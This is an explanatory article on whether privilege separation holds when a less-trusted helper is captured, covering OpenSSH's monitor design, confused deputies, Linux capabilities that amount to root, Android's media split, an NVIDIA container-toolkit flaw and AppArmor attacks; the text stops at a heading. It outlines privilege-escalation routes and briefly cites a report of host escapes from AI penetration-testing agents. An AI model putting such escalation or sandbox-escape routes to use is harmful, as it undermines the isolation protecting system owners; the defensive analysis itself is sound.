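# Does privilege separation still isolate a system when a less-trusted helper component can be exploited?

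## What privilege separation promises, and on what conditions

Privilege separation divides a program, or a larger system, into parts that run with different rights, so that most of the code has few of them. It is meant to limit the damage of a break-in. An attacker who takes over one part should gain only the ability to do what that part could do. The mail servers qmail and Postfix were early examples. The best-documented example is OpenSSH, a free implementation of the SSH protocol for secure remote login. Hypervisors, which run several virtual machines on one computer, use the same idea, and so do the restricted environments in which AI agents run their commands.

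Privilege separation follows the principle of least privilege, which goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and holds that every program and every user should work with the fewest rights the job needs. The same paper's glossary defines "complete isolation" as a separation into compartments with no flow of information or control between them. A privilege-separated program cannot have complete isolation, because the part with few rights is useful only if it can get the part with many rights to do things for it. Some flow between them must therefore remain, and an attacker who takes over the part with few rights can use it.

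### The parts, and three kinds of helper

A compartment is a part of the system with its own memory and rights, which a kernel, hypervisor, compiler or processor keeps separate from those of other parts. The privileged side is the compartment with the rights worth protecting, such as access to the administrator's account or a signing key. A helper is a component that the designers trust less than the privileged side but that, unlike an outsider, has some rights of its own or a channel to the privileged side. The interface is everything through which compartments affect one another, including calls, messages, shared memory and files. The trusted computing base is all the code and hardware that must behave correctly for the isolation to hold. It always includes the processor and whatever enforces the boundary, and often a kernel, a compiler or some libraries.

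Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 production systems of this sort. They define compartmentalization as a policy that splits a program into compartments, together with the enforcement of that policy while the program runs. A perfectly enforced policy may still give a component too many rights, and a careful policy gives little protection if the kernel is vulnerable. They also distinguish designs by which part they protect. A sandbox restricts the rights of an untrusted part to protect the rest, as in OpenSSH. A safebox restricts the rights of everything else to protect one trusted part, typically the code that holds cryptographic keys. Mutual distrust removes each side's rights over the other. A reviewer has to establish which of these protections a design is claimed to provide, since a plain sandbox does not protect the helper from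 the privileged side.

Some helpers have no rights beyond their channel. The OpenSSH process that reads network traffic before anyone has logged in comes close to this, since it is meant only to use the processor, talk to the network and send requests. Other helpers are partially privileged, meaning they hold some of the privileged side's rights but supposedly not all. For example, the OpenSSH process that serves a session after login can do whatever the user can do, which is part of what the administrator can do. Such a helper may be more powerful than it appears, because a right that looks small may convert into a large one. A third kind of helper uses its own rights at someone else's request, and can do damage even if no one has taken control of it.

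*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave that last problem its name, with a story from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Its staff had added code to the compiler that collected statistics on the use of language features in the file (SYSX)STAT. To let the compiler write that file, they gave it a "home files license", the right to write any file in its own directory. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing file in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the license and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

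Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. If the compiler refused file names in other directories, users would lose a useful feature. If it refused names in SYSX, it would block people with legitimate access to that directory. If it refused only (SYSX)BILL, the other sensitive files there would stay exposed. The code was correct until someone added the license. He concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Tymshare added a system call to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

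His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and authorizes whoever presents the ticket to use that object. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

A confused deputy is a component induced to use its rights by someone who lacks them. The idea applies to helpers and also to the privileged side of a privilege-separated program. That side is a deputy by design, because its job is to use its rights on request, and the requests come from the component an attacker is most likely to capture.

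### OpenSSH in 2003

An SSH server needs the rights of the superuser, the Unix account with access to everything, for as long as a connection lasts. It uses the machine's private host key whenever the client and server renew their encryption keys, and it opens a pseudo-terminal, a software substitute for a screen and keyboard, when the user wants one. In older versions, a single superuser process did this work and also parsed data from strangers on the network, so an attacker who exploited one parsing bug could take control of the machine. An external sandbox helped little because it cannot detect whether a user has logged in and so has to permit everything a logged-in user might do.

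*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) described the split that replaced this. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child process that gives up its privileges. The child confines itself to an empty directory, where it can't create anything or see the rest of the file system, and switches to user and group identities that nothing else uses. It then handles all the network traffic. Unix already keeps the memory of separate processes apart, so the design needs no special kernel support. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends a request over a socket to the monitor, which validates the request, carries it out and returns the result.

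Most requests are for information. The child sends a length, a number for the type of request, and the data. The designers' rule for these requests was that the interface should never export a secret. For example, the child needs a signature made with the private host key to prove the server's identity, so the interface lets it request the signature but not the key. Similarly, in challenge-response logins, the monitor creates the challenge, keeps its own copy, and checks the user's response against that copy, so a captured child cannot substitute an easier challenge.

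When the child requests a capability, it receives an open file that it could not open itself. Unix lets one process pass a file descriptor, the handle of an open file, to another. When a user wants a terminal, for example, the monitor opens the device, makes the user its owner and passes the descriptor to the child.

Change of identity is the awkward case because, once a login succeeds, the child has to become a process with the user's rights, and most Unix systems give an unprivileged process no way to do that. The child therefore exports its state (encryption keys, packet counters, buffered network data and the state of the compression library) to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new process, which takes on the user's identity and imports the state. The paper says that "exporting state is messy". Part of the state is sent as packed data, while the compression state is kept in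 memory that the child and the monitor share. A privileged process therefore has to accept a good deal of data from a process that an attacker may control.

The monitor does not accept every request at every moment. It follows the login as a finite-state machine, a model with a fixed set of stages and fixed rules for moving between them, and each stage has its own short list of valid requests. For version 2 of the protocol the sequence runs as follows:

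1. At the start the child may request parameters for the key exchange, once, and a signature to authenticate that exchange.
2. After the key exchange it may only submit a user name for validation.
3. After that it may submit passwords, public keys or other proofs of identity.
4. After a successful login a separate list applies, mainly for renewing keys and for opening and closing terminals.

If the child sends a request out of turn, the monitor terminates, which ends the connection. Only the monitor decides whether a login has succeeded. An attacker who controls the child can send the monitor any bytes, but no message lets the child declare a user logged in.

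Privilege separation required modest changes to OpenSSH. Provos and colleagues altered about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines, or 2 percent, and added about 3,000 for the monitor and for packing data. The monitor proper came to 900 lines. Including code from the OpenSSL and zlib libraries, 67.7 percent of the lines ran without privilege. For OpenSSH's own code, the share was about three quarters. The slowdown on a laptop of the period was too small to matter. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with privilege separation and 0.767 without it, a difference within the spread of the measurements, and transfer times for a 10-megabyte file were just as close. This is expected, because the socket between the two processes never carries bulk data.

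From the line count, the paper estimates that two thirds of future programming errors will not lead to privilege escalation. This back-of-the-envelope figure, as the paper calls it, depends on errors being spread evenly through the code, which they probably are not. Attackers look first at code that parses hostile input, which favors the split. But the privileged third contains about 4,100 lines of OpenSSL, including the public-key routines, and the monitor runs such routines on signatures supplied by the client.

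The better evidence is the list of flaws in earlier versions that the split would have contained.

| Flaw | Stage | Attacker's gain without the split |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in a packet-checking function, the CRC32 attack detector | Before login | Superuser rights, with no account |
| Memory error in zlib, a third-party compression library | Before login | Possibly superuser rights, with no account |
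| Error in challenge-response authentication | Before login | Superuser rights, with no account |
| Off-by-one error in the code for channels | After login | Superuser rights, from an ordinary account |
| Error in the passing of Kerberos tickets | After login | Superuser rights, from an ordinary account |

With the split, an attacker who exploited a flaw from before login would control a process confined to an empty directory, and one who exploited a flaw from after login would have only the rights of their own account. The zlib flaw is the strongest example because no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found it. Some of the flaws were also discovered only after the split was built, so it was not designed around them. But this argument rests on old bug reports, and every flaw on the list is on the child's side of the boundary. The list is good evidence that the risky code belonged in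 the child, but it is little evidence of how well the monitor resists a compromised child.

### The promise as a conditional

The introduction to the 2003 paper says that, ideally, an error causes only "denial of service to the adversary himself". The conclusion states without qualification that errors in the unprivileged part cannot lead to privilege escalation. The security analysis is more careful, and starts by assuming that the attacker has complete control of the child and can use every system call the child can make.

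It is right to start by assuming that the less-trusted component can be exploited, and the case for doing so has grown stronger. In the notes to OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026), the developers say they have received a large number of security bug reports, many written by AI models or with their help. Different people have repeatedly found the same bug independently, so the developers infer that attackers who report nothing can probably find these bugs too.

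With capture granted, the promise takes this form. A captured helper gains only its own rights if:

1. those rights are small;
2. the privileged side survives hostile requests; and
3. the kernel or hypervisor beneath both holds.

Privilege separation promises to limit what an attacker can read and change, but not to keep the system available. A compromised child process can still use up memory or processor time. Provos and colleagues put denial of service outside the scope of their design, though they suggest limiting the resources a child can consume.

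The helper's rights need to be small for two reasons. If they are broad, confining an attacker to them achieves little. Even modest rights may also help an attacker gain further access. The 2003 paper considers what an attacker could try after taking over the child process. The child's separate identity stops it from interfering with other processes, and its empty directory keeps it away from files. But the design could not stop it from opening local network connections, and some services trust any connection that comes from the right address. The paper also notes that the child might collect information useful for attacking a different service.

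Eight years later, in *sandbox pre-auth privsep child* (Miller, 2011), OpenSSH developer Damien Miller returned to this gap. He pointed out that a compromised child could still make new network connections and attack the local kernel, and he proposed restricting it further. The strictest of his sandboxes, for OpenBSD, allowed the child 14 system calls and killed it if it made any other. This was possible only because the developers had just moved logging into the monitor, so the child no longer needed to open a socket. Designers often face this trade-off, in which taking a right away from the helper requires adding a service to the interface.

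A helper can also hold sensitive data inherited from its parent, because a Unix child process starts as a copy of the parent's memory and keeps what was there unless the program clears it. *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?* (Miller, 2024) set out a plan for separate programs with "no address-space inheritance", and OpenSSH's *release 10.0* (2025) moved the user authentication code into its own program.

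It isn't always obvious what should count as a right. The SSH team at Sun, the computer maker, accepted privilege separation in principle but disagreed with OpenSSH's design, and opened its alternative proposal by asking what privilege is. In the 2003 design, for example, a process captured after login can run any command as the user. Its designers think this is harmless because the user could run those commands anyway, but that isn't true on servers that limit an account to certain commands. They acknowledge that a three-process version might suit such servers better.

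Provos and colleagues warn that a captured child could send malformed requests to exploit errors in the monitor, and write that "it is important to carefully audit the interface". Their defenses are strict checks, a small number of valid requests, and termination at the first invalid one. These are sensible measures that the monitor's maintainers must keep up, but they don't prove that the monitor is sound, and researchers later found flaws in it. The maintenance is also never finished. The notes to OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) list stricter validation of the state that passes between the separated processes, the same kind of traffic that Provos and colleagues had found messy 23 years earlier.

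To survive a request, the privileged side must return the correct result as well as avoid crashing. Help Net Security's *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (2026) describes a failure of the password check, a task that the 2003 design assigns to the monitor. On Alpine Linux and some similar systems, when the C library failed to hash a password, it returned the same character that marks an account as having no password, and the server treated the match as a successful login. If the check wrongly accepts a password, an attacker doesn't need to take over any component. According to LWN's *Critical security vulnerability affects OpenSSH on Alpine Linux systems*, Miller places the root cause outside OpenSSH. That is fair, but it also shows that the trusted computing base extends beyond the code its owners wrote.

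The 2003 paper assumes that the system-call interface is secure, but a footnote adds that this assumption "does not always hold", because a bug in OpenBSD's select system call had let an attacker run code inside the kernel. An attacker who can do that can bypass the separation between monitor and child, since the kernel enforces it. Miller's short list of system calls helps here as well, because a child that can make fewer calls can reach fewer kernel bugs. The list helps only if the sandbox is running, though. Until release 10.4, a Linux OpenSSH server that failed to start its sandbox logged the error and continued without it. OpenSSH now treats that failure as fatal.

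Privilege separation also depends on the processor beneath the kernel. Lefeuvre and colleagues count Spectre and Meltdown among the attacks that have broken the memory separation that processes depend on. Both exploit hardware flaws, using work that a processor does speculatively and then discards, so writing the monitor more carefully would not have prevented them.

Whether isolation survives the compromise of a helper therefore depends on what the helper can reach with its own rights, how the privileged monitor handles anything the helper may send, and how much of the layer beneath is exposed to the helper. A flaw in any one of these is enough for the attacker. Checking them in this order can save work, because if the helper's own rights are broad enough, isolation fails however well the monitor is written.

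## Listing what a captured helper can reach

Capturing a helper usually gives an attacker more than the helper's own rights. A more privileged program may later execute a file that the helper wrote, or use its own rights to carry out the helper's requests. The helper's reach is everything it can read, change or cause to happen, directly or through other components. A reviewer can work out most of this without finding any bugs, because it depends mainly on what the design permits.

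The method has three steps:

1. List the components. Include the ones that designers tend to leave off their diagrams, such as updaters, backup jobs, startup scripts and any file that two programs share.
2. Draw an arrow from component A to component B wherever control of A gives control of B. This is the case if A writes something that B executes, holds B's password or key, or may debug or reconfigure B.
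3. Start at the helper and follow the arrows until they lead to nothing new.

A captured helper can reach every component along the chains of control that start from it. Each link gives control in only one direction. A program that starts a parser controls the parser, but the parser doesn't control that program merely by returning results to it.

### A worked example

A hypothetical server has six components. A parser reads documents from strangers and writes to a cache. An updater, which runs as root (the superuser), executes whatever is in the cache. The updater can replace the core, the program that does the server's main work, and the core can send the key store any command. A log collector on a separate machine receives messages from the other components only after validation.

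| From | To | Arrow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Cache | Yes | The parser writes the cache |
| Cache | Updater | Yes | The updater executes what the cache holds |
| Updater | Core | Yes | The updater can replace the core's program file |
| Core | Key store | Yes | The key store obeys the core |
| Any of these | Log collector | No | The collector receives only validated messages |

A captured parser can reach five of the six components, including itself, but not the log collector. Yet a reviewer who looked up the parser's permissions would find only the right to write to a single directory. The log collector is safe partly because it runs on another machine. If it ran on the same machine as the updater, the updater could use its root rights to overwrite it, and validating the messages would not prevent that.

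Now suppose the updater verifies a signature on each file before executing it, and the developers keep the signing key elsewhere. An attacker who captures the parser can then reach only the parser and the cache, and no longer the updater, the core or the key store. The attacker can still fill the cache with junk, but the updater won't run it. Strengthening the key store would have helped much less, because the core is allowed to use it and the attacker would have controlled the core.

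The signature check removes the arrow from the parser to the updater only if the parser can't bypass the check. The parser must not be able to change the public key the updater uses. The updater must execute the same bytes it verified, because otherwise the parser could swap the file after the check. The updater must also refuse old versions, since an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. The verification code now reads data from a component that an attacker may control, so a bug there could restore the arrow.

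Simple arrows can't represent every design. Some updaters require signatures from two people, so an attacker has to control both. Drawing an arrow from each signer would suggest that controlling one is enough, while leaving the arrows out would hide the risk, so it is better to write the condition on the diagram.

Arrows also show only control, and a helper that can read a password file has a serious right even if it controls nothing yet. The diagram therefore needs to list what each component within reach can read, change and contact. *Clean Application Compartmentalization with SOAAP* (Gudka, Watson and colleagues, 2015) sorts these rights into access to things outside the application, such as an open file, the ability to communicate with other compartments, and data, including whatever earlier tasks left in memory.

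The SOAAP tool produces part of this list from source code that a programmer has annotated. In one example, a small program decrypts and decompresses files inside a sandbox. The tool reports that a new flaw in the decryption code would let an attacker read the input file and write the output file, but would not give general access to the system. It also warns that a reused sandbox still contains the previous user's key. Wiping the key prevents accidental leaks, but an attacker who controls the sandbox can skip the wiping. Using a fresh sandbox for each file is safer but slower. The tool can also show what would happen if a whole library, or all of one supplier's code, were hostile.

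What a captured helper can reach depends on what enforces the boundary. In SOAAP's model, a sandbox that relies on chroot, the Unix call that confines a process to one directory, can still make every system call. Under the strict form of seccomp, a Linux filter on system calls, the same code can make only four. SOAAP also needs all the code it analyses to be linked into one program, so it is unlikely to detect that a separate updater executes files from the cache. Someone still has to record that connection by hand.

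### Linux capabilities: partial rights that amount to full rights

The hardest arrows to see start from a right that looks limited. Linux divides root's power into capabilities that an administrator can grant separately. (They share only a name with the unforgeable tickets that Hardy proposed.) According to Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, the goal is for a compromised program with a few capabilities to be able to do less damage than the same program running as root.

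In January 2011 Brad Spengler, the developer of the grsecurity patches for Linux, examined the 35 capabilities of Linux 2.6.37 in grsecurity's *False Boundaries and Arbitrary Code Execution*. For each capability, he assumed that an attacker fully controlled a non-root process holding only that capability, and he looked for a way to gain full root. The current copy of his post lists 19 capabilities for which he found one. LWN's notice at the time, *Spengler* (2011), gave the number as 20. The counts probably differ because Spengler asked readers for corrections and revised the list as they arrived.

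| Capability | What it permits | Why Spengler counts it as root |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_SYS_MODULE | Loading code into the kernel | The attacker can change the kernel itself |
| CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Debugging any process | The attacker can take over a process that has more rights |
| CAP_CHOWN | Changing the owner of any file | The attacker can take over the password file |
| CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH | Reading any file | The attacker can read password hashes and root's SSH keys |
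| CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL | Configuring the audit system | The attacker can record what an administrator types, including the root password |

CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH is the most instructive of these because it leads to root, even though a right to read looks harmless to anyone worried about changes to the system. Some of the files the process can read contain credentials, including root's, and being able to obtain root's credential is one of the reasons for drawing an arrow in the diagram.

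Spengler marks 16 of the 19 routes as generally applicable and three as dependent on how the machine is set up. He thinks another three capabilities, for killing processes, administering the network and using raw network access, would very likely lead to root in practice. He knew of no route for most of the rest, including CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, which lets a program use the low-numbered network ports.

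He then checked his own machine, where nine services, including the SSH server, the Apache web server and Postfix, needed some capability after startup. Each needed at least one from the list of 19, so giving a service "only the capabilities it needs" would have protected none of them against a full takeover. He points out that the split in OpenSSH still has value, because with proper privilege separation the powerful part need not be the part exposed to the network.

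Linux now has 41 capabilities, six more than in 2011. Kernel developers added three of the new ones, in Linux 5.8 and 5.9, so that programs could do some privileged work without CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a catch-all that covers mounting file systems and dozens of other operations. A program that needs only performance monitoring can now hold CAP_PERFMON instead. However, CAP_SYS_ADMIN still permits everything that the three new capabilities permit, and one could still plausibly call it "the new root", according to the Linux man-pages. Spengler's figure describes a 2011 kernel, so it doesn't translate to 19 of 41 today. The kinds of route he found are more likely to still apply than the count, because some of his routes relied on details of the systems of that period and six capabilities didn't exist for him to test.

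Readers on LWN objected that Spengler's assumption was too strong, because many bugs don't give an attacker full control. In the discussion below *Spengler*, one reader considered a service whose bug lets an attacker choose which file it writes. If the service runs as root, the attacker can overwrite the password file. If it runs as an ordinary user without the capability to bypass file permissions, the same bug is much less useful, even if the service holds some other capability from Spengler's list. Another reader added that waiting days for an administrator to type a password is very different from getting root at once.

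Both points are good reasons to prefer capabilities to running everything as root, but they concern how likely a capture is and how long an attacker needs afterwards. A captured helper is by definition under the attacker's full control, as Spengler also assumes. A reviewer listing what it can reach should therefore treat a capability that leads to root as equivalent to root.

Administrators still grant more of these rights than their programs need. *KubeCap* (2026) examines Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. A container packages a program with its files and runs it apart from other programs on the same kernel. Kubernetes has no fixed default set of capabilities, so a container may keep a substantial set from the software that starts it unless someone explicitly drops the unnecessary ones. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) reports host escapes against 10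 of 12 AI agents for penetration testing, and extra container privileges were one of the two main causes.

### Android's mediaserver before and after 2016

Dividing a component can greatly shorten the list. Until 2016, Android handled media in one process called mediaserver. It decoded video and audio files, which often come from strangers, and according to Android's documentation it also had access to the camera, audio, the video driver, files and the network. Anyone who captured the decoding code gained access to all of these, although decoding a video requires almost none of them.

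In 2015, researchers disclosed a series of bugs in libstagefright, the library inside mediaserver that did much of this work. *Hardening the media stack* (Austin and Vander Stoep, 2016) describes these bugs as the background to the redesign in Android 7.0. Google's engineers wanted to stop bugs from becoming vulnerabilities, and to contain the ones they missed by isolating the components that handle untrusted content and reducing their privileges.

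Google split mediaserver into several processes and gave each far fewer permissions. Android Authority, citing Google's announcement, reported that only cameraserver may now use the camera and only audioserver may use Bluetooth. Android's *Media framework hardening* adds that parts of the playback pipeline moved into sandboxed processes specific to each app. Phone and chip makers had to adapt their own media code to the new architecture.

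The diagram shows the old design as a single box with every right listed beside it. In the new design, the code that parses a hostile video has few rights of its own, and an attacker who wants the camera must get through another process. According to Android's documentation, this significantly reduces the severity of most media vulnerabilities. That is the vendor's own assessment, but the list of permissions supports it for direct rights. The new processes still communicate with one another, so an analyst has to check each channel between them before concluding that the camera is out of reach.

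### NVIDIA's container toolkit: a helper with the host's rights

A helper that runs only briefly, during setup, is easier to overlook than mediaserver, whose designers could see that it held too many rights. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects containers to the graphics processors of their host, the machine that runs them. Each time a container starts, the toolkit runs small programs called hooks, and at least one of these ran as a privileged process on the host.

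*NVIDIAScape*, by the security company Wiz, reports that this hook inherited environment variables from the container's image, the package that holds the container's files. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives at startup, and some influence which code it loads. The hook's working directory was also the container's file system. Whoever built the image could therefore make the hook load code from the image and run it with the host's rights.

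The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. It affected all versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, but versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one mode of operation. NVIDIA learned of it in May 2025 at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin and published a security bulletin that July. In the official US record, NVD's *CVE-2025-23266 Detail* (2025), NVIDIA classifies the flaw as an untrusted search path, meaning a program looks for code in a place someone else controls.

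As with the updater in the worked example, a component with few rights writes something that a component with many rights executes. A diagram with one box for the container and another for the host would show a boundary with no arrow across it. The arrow appears only when the hook has its own box. Short-lived setup programs therefore belong on the list of components, along with their inputs, which include environment variables and the working directory as well as explicit messages.

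The consequences were worst for cloud providers that run different customers' containers on shared hardware. According to Wiz, a malicious customer could have taken full control of the host and then reached the data and AI models of every other customer on it. The host didn't have to be exposed to the internet, because the attack arrived inside the container image. NVIDIA's main workaround for users who couldn't upgrade was to switch the hook off, which removes both the helper and its access to the host. Wiz also recommends adding a stronger barrier between customers than containers alone, such as virtual machines.

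### Reach through deputies

The hook ran automatically. Other privileged programs run only when called, and a captured helper may be able to call them. On a typical Linux system these include su and sudo, which start with root's rights no matter who runs them, so that they can change a user's identity or run approved commands. They also include system services that accept requests from any local process, desktop portals that open files for sandboxed applications, and crash handlers that collect the memory of failed programs. Each is a potential confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, but none appears in the helper's own permissions.

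*CrackArmor* (2026), from the security company Qualys, shows how far such deputies can extend an attacker's reach. AppArmor is a part of the Linux kernel that limits what individual programs may do, according to a profile for each. Ubuntu, Debian and SUSE enable it by default. Administrators load, replace and remove profiles by writing to special files that the kernel provides. Qualys noticed that any local user could open these files, although attempts to write to them failed.

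The kernel decided whether to accept data when a process wrote it, based on that process's rights. An ordinary user could therefore open one of the files and pass the open file to a privileged program to use for its output. When that program wrote to the file, the kernel accepted the data because the program was privileged. Most privileged programs don't let a user control their exact output, but Qualys found that su has a mode in which it relays data between two unprivileged programs. Using su this way, a user with no special rights could load, replace or remove any profile.

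This let the attacker reconfigure the restrictions on every program that AppArmor confines. The attacker could remove a service's profile, which takes away its protection, or load one so strict that the service stops working. Qualys demonstrated the second by locking legitimate users out of an SSH server.

An attacker can also use a strict profile to gain root. When something goes wrong, sudo emails the administrator, and on Ubuntu it gives up root's rights before starting the mail program. Qualys loaded a profile that prevented sudo from changing its identity. Sudo failed to give up root but continued anyway, so Postfix's mail program ran as root with settings the attacker had chosen. The attack combined steps by three privileged programs and the kernel, and the attacker started with none of root's rights.

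This route required Postfix, which Ubuntu no longer installs by default, and sudo's maintainers had already fixed their part of it in November 2025 after an independent report. A second route went through the kernel. Qualys found nine vulnerabilities in AppArmor, including the confused-deputy flaw, and at least two of the others gave an attacker full root. Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* confirms that on ordinary hosts an attacker needs the confused-deputy flaw to exploit the rest. Spengler had suspected a similar problem in 2011. He knew of no route to root from the capability for administering policies like AppArmor's, but said the code that loads them probably treats its input as highly trusted. A capability with no known route to root may therefore still be unsafe.

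Whether a captured helper could have used these deputies depends on its credentials and restrictions. Qualys's demonstration started from an ordinary user account, and su asked for that user's password, which an attacker who has taken over a background service may not have. An OpenSSH child process limited to 14 system calls in an empty directory would have had no su to run. Linux's no_new_privs setting also stops a process and its descendants from gaining rights by starting a program like su. A reviewer should therefore list every privileged program and service that the helper can start or contact, and determine what the helper can make each one do.

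### Passing a handle instead of a name

Many deputies make the same mistake as Hardy's compiler. They accept a name and look it up with their own rights. If the helper must instead pass a handle to one object, such as an open file descriptor, the deputy has no name to look up, and the helper can offer only objects it could open itself.

Gudka and colleagues describe giving a sandbox a connected socket and an output file instead of access to the whole file system. Capsicum, a sandboxing system they discuss, can also restrict which operations a process may perform on each descriptor. A captured sandbox can then misuse those two objects only in the permitted ways, and it can't open anything else. The container's settings could change which library NVIDIA's hook loaded because the hook found the library by name. They could not have done so if the hook had received a handle to a library that the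 host had already opened.

A component that gives away a handle loses control over its use. *Privtrans* (Brumley and Song, 2004) presents a tool that automatically splits C programs into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged part. When the unprivileged part needs a raw network socket, the monitor creates the socket but keeps the descriptor and returns only an index number. To change a setting on the socket, the unprivileged part sends the index back and asks the monitor to make the change. The monitor can therefore check every use, which it could not do after passing on the descriptor. But every operation needs another request, and the interface grows. Handing over the descriptor makes sense if the helper may use the object in any way. If only some uses are acceptable, an index or a descriptor with restricted rights is safer.

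CrackArmor shows the limit of this technique. The attacker passed the deputy a handle, but this didn't protect the deputy because anyone could open AppArmor's special files. The kernel checked permission only when the deputy wrote to them, and it checked the deputy's own rights. A handle protects a deputy only if the system checks permission when someone opens the object and then ignores the rights of whoever uses the handle, as in Hardy's proposal, where the ticket carries the authority.

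### Bernstein's objection

Daniel J. Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, thinks that designers who concentrate on restricting rights are working on the wrong problem. His paper *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007) reviews qmail's design and sets out standards of partitioning that the design fails to meet. In a passage that Schneier on Security's *Thoughts on the Security of qmail* quotes, he calls the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He accepts that it might reduce the damage from some holes, but argues that minimizing privilege is not the same as minimizing the amount of trusted code and brings nobody closer to a secure system. He defines untrusted code as code that "cannot violate the user's security requirements", as quoted in a 2018 blog commentary with the same title as his paper.

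Lecture slides from the University of Minnesota give the example of the Netscape browser, which used a separate helper to look up internet addresses. Suppose a designer cuts off the helper's access to the user's files, which a bug in the helper could otherwise expose. An attacker who captures the helper can still return false addresses that direct the browser to the attacker's own machine, and read the user's private web data there. The user therefore still has to trust the helper, even though it has fewer rights.

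Most of the cases above support Bernstein. A process reduced from full root to a single capability on Spengler's list has lost nearly all its nominal privilege but is still as trusted as before. The parser in the worked example had only one right. In CrackArmor the attacker began with an ordinary account, so removing that account's rights one by one might have changed nothing while su remained available. The important factor in each case was how much other code would act on what the attacker supplied.

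Mediaserver is the best counterexample. His definition refers to the user's requirements, and a user has several, so the same code can be trusted for one requirement and untrusted for another, as the table illustrates. If one requirement is that strangers must not watch through the camera, the video decoder was trusted code before 2016. Google then took away one of its privileges, and the decoder was no longer trusted for that requirement, provided that the channels between the new processes are secure. It is still trusted to show the right picture, since a captured decoder can show anything.

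| Captured component | Requirement | Can it violate the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Parser, updater runs anything in the cache | Keys stay under the owner's control | Yes |
| Parser, updater verifies signatures | Keys stay under the owner's control | No, if the verification holds |
| Parser, updater verifies signatures | Parsed results are correct | Yes |
| Media decoder before 2016 | The camera stays private | Yes |
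| Media decoder after 2016 | The camera stays private | No, if the channels hold |
| Service that may read any file | Only administrators have root | Yes |
| Container using NVIDIA's toolkit before the fix | Other customers' data stays private | Yes |

Bernstein is therefore right that reducing privilege and reducing trusted code are different aims, and that designers often achieve the first and assume they have achieved the second. But he goes too far in saying that reducing privilege brings no one closer to security. Removing a right sometimes leaves a component unable to violate a requirement, which reduces the amount of trusted code for that requirement. Even when it doesn't, limiting the damage is worthwhile. *Qmail retrospective* (2025), a reply to Bernstein, compares an attacker who crashes an online shop with one who steals its customers' names, addresses and card details.

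The person drawing the diagram therefore needs to write down the requirements before removing any rights. Cutting Netscape's address helper off from the user's files would have protected those files. But if the requirements had also included keeping web data private, the diagram would have needed an arrow from the helper to the browser's connections, and that arrow would have remained after the helper lost access to the files.

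## Checking the interface between the helper and the privileged side

Android's video decoder can no longer use the camera directly, but an attacker who takes control of the decoder might still reach the camera by exploiting a flaw in a process that accepts the decoder's messages. A reviewer must therefore check both what a helper is allowed to do and how the code that receives its messages handles everything it could send.

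### How a safe function call becomes unsafe

Functions inside a single program rarely check what they receive from one another. If one passes another the address of a buffer and its length, the receiving function uses them as given. Checking would add little security, because the whole program shares one memory and an attacker who controlled the caller would already control the rest. When developers put the two functions in separate compartments, an attacker who takes over the caller controls only its compartment, but can escape it by passing an address that the other side uses without checking.

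*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ImageMagick, a program that converts images between formats. ImageMagick uses the libghostscript library to interpret PostScript files. The library has a history of serious vulnerabilities, which makes it an obvious candidate for a sandbox. The research tool Cali can build one automatically. It finds the data that the program and the library share, places it in shared memory, and runs the library in its own process.

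ImageMagick also gives the library a callback, a function inside ImageMagick that the library calls when it has a message to report. The library supplies the message, its length and the address to store it at, and the callback copies the message there. This is reasonable in an undivided program. After the split, the callback runs in ImageMagick's process with ImageMagick's rights, but the library still supplies all three values. An attacker who controls the library can therefore write any data anywhere in ImageMagick's memory, at any time and as often as they like. The attacker doesn't need to breach the barrier between the two processes, because ImageMagick acts as a confused deputy and does the writing itself.

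A compartment-interface vulnerability is a flaw that lets one compartment harm another through the interface between them. A compromised library can attack the program that calls it by returning a bad value, and a compromised program can attack a library that protects secrets by passing it bad arguments.

### Eight kinds of interface flaw

Lefeuvre and colleagues divide these flaws into three classes and eight subclasses. The examples in the table use a hypothetical photo viewer whose image decoder runs as a helper and is under an attacker's control.

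| Class | Subclass | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Exposed address | The viewer sends a record whose unused bytes still contain an address from its own memory |
| Data leakage | Exposed confidential data | The viewer reuses a buffer that still contains part of another user's photo |
| Data corruption | Corrupted pointer | The decoder returns the address of the viewer's saved passwords as the address of the finished picture |
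| Data corruption | Corrupted size or index | The decoder reports a picture larger than the buffer the viewer has set aside |
| Data corruption | Corrupted object | The decoder returns a caption without the marker that ends a piece of text, and the viewer reads on into other data |
| Timing or order | Calls out of order | The decoder calls the viewer's drawing function before the function that prepares the screen |
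| Timing or order | Corrupted lock | The decoder marks a shared lock as free while the viewer is still using the data it protects |
| Timing or order | Change after the check | The decoder changes the picture's width after the viewer has checked it |

Operating systems place a program's memory at random locations to make attacks harder, and leaking an address undoes some of that protection. In ImageMagick, the leaked address could determine where the library writes.

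Corrupted objects are the hardest to check for. A tool can often check whether an address lies inside the sandbox, but whether an object is valid depends on what the application uses it for. For example, a well-formed user name can still belong to the wrong person.

### Searching for flaws with ConfFuzz

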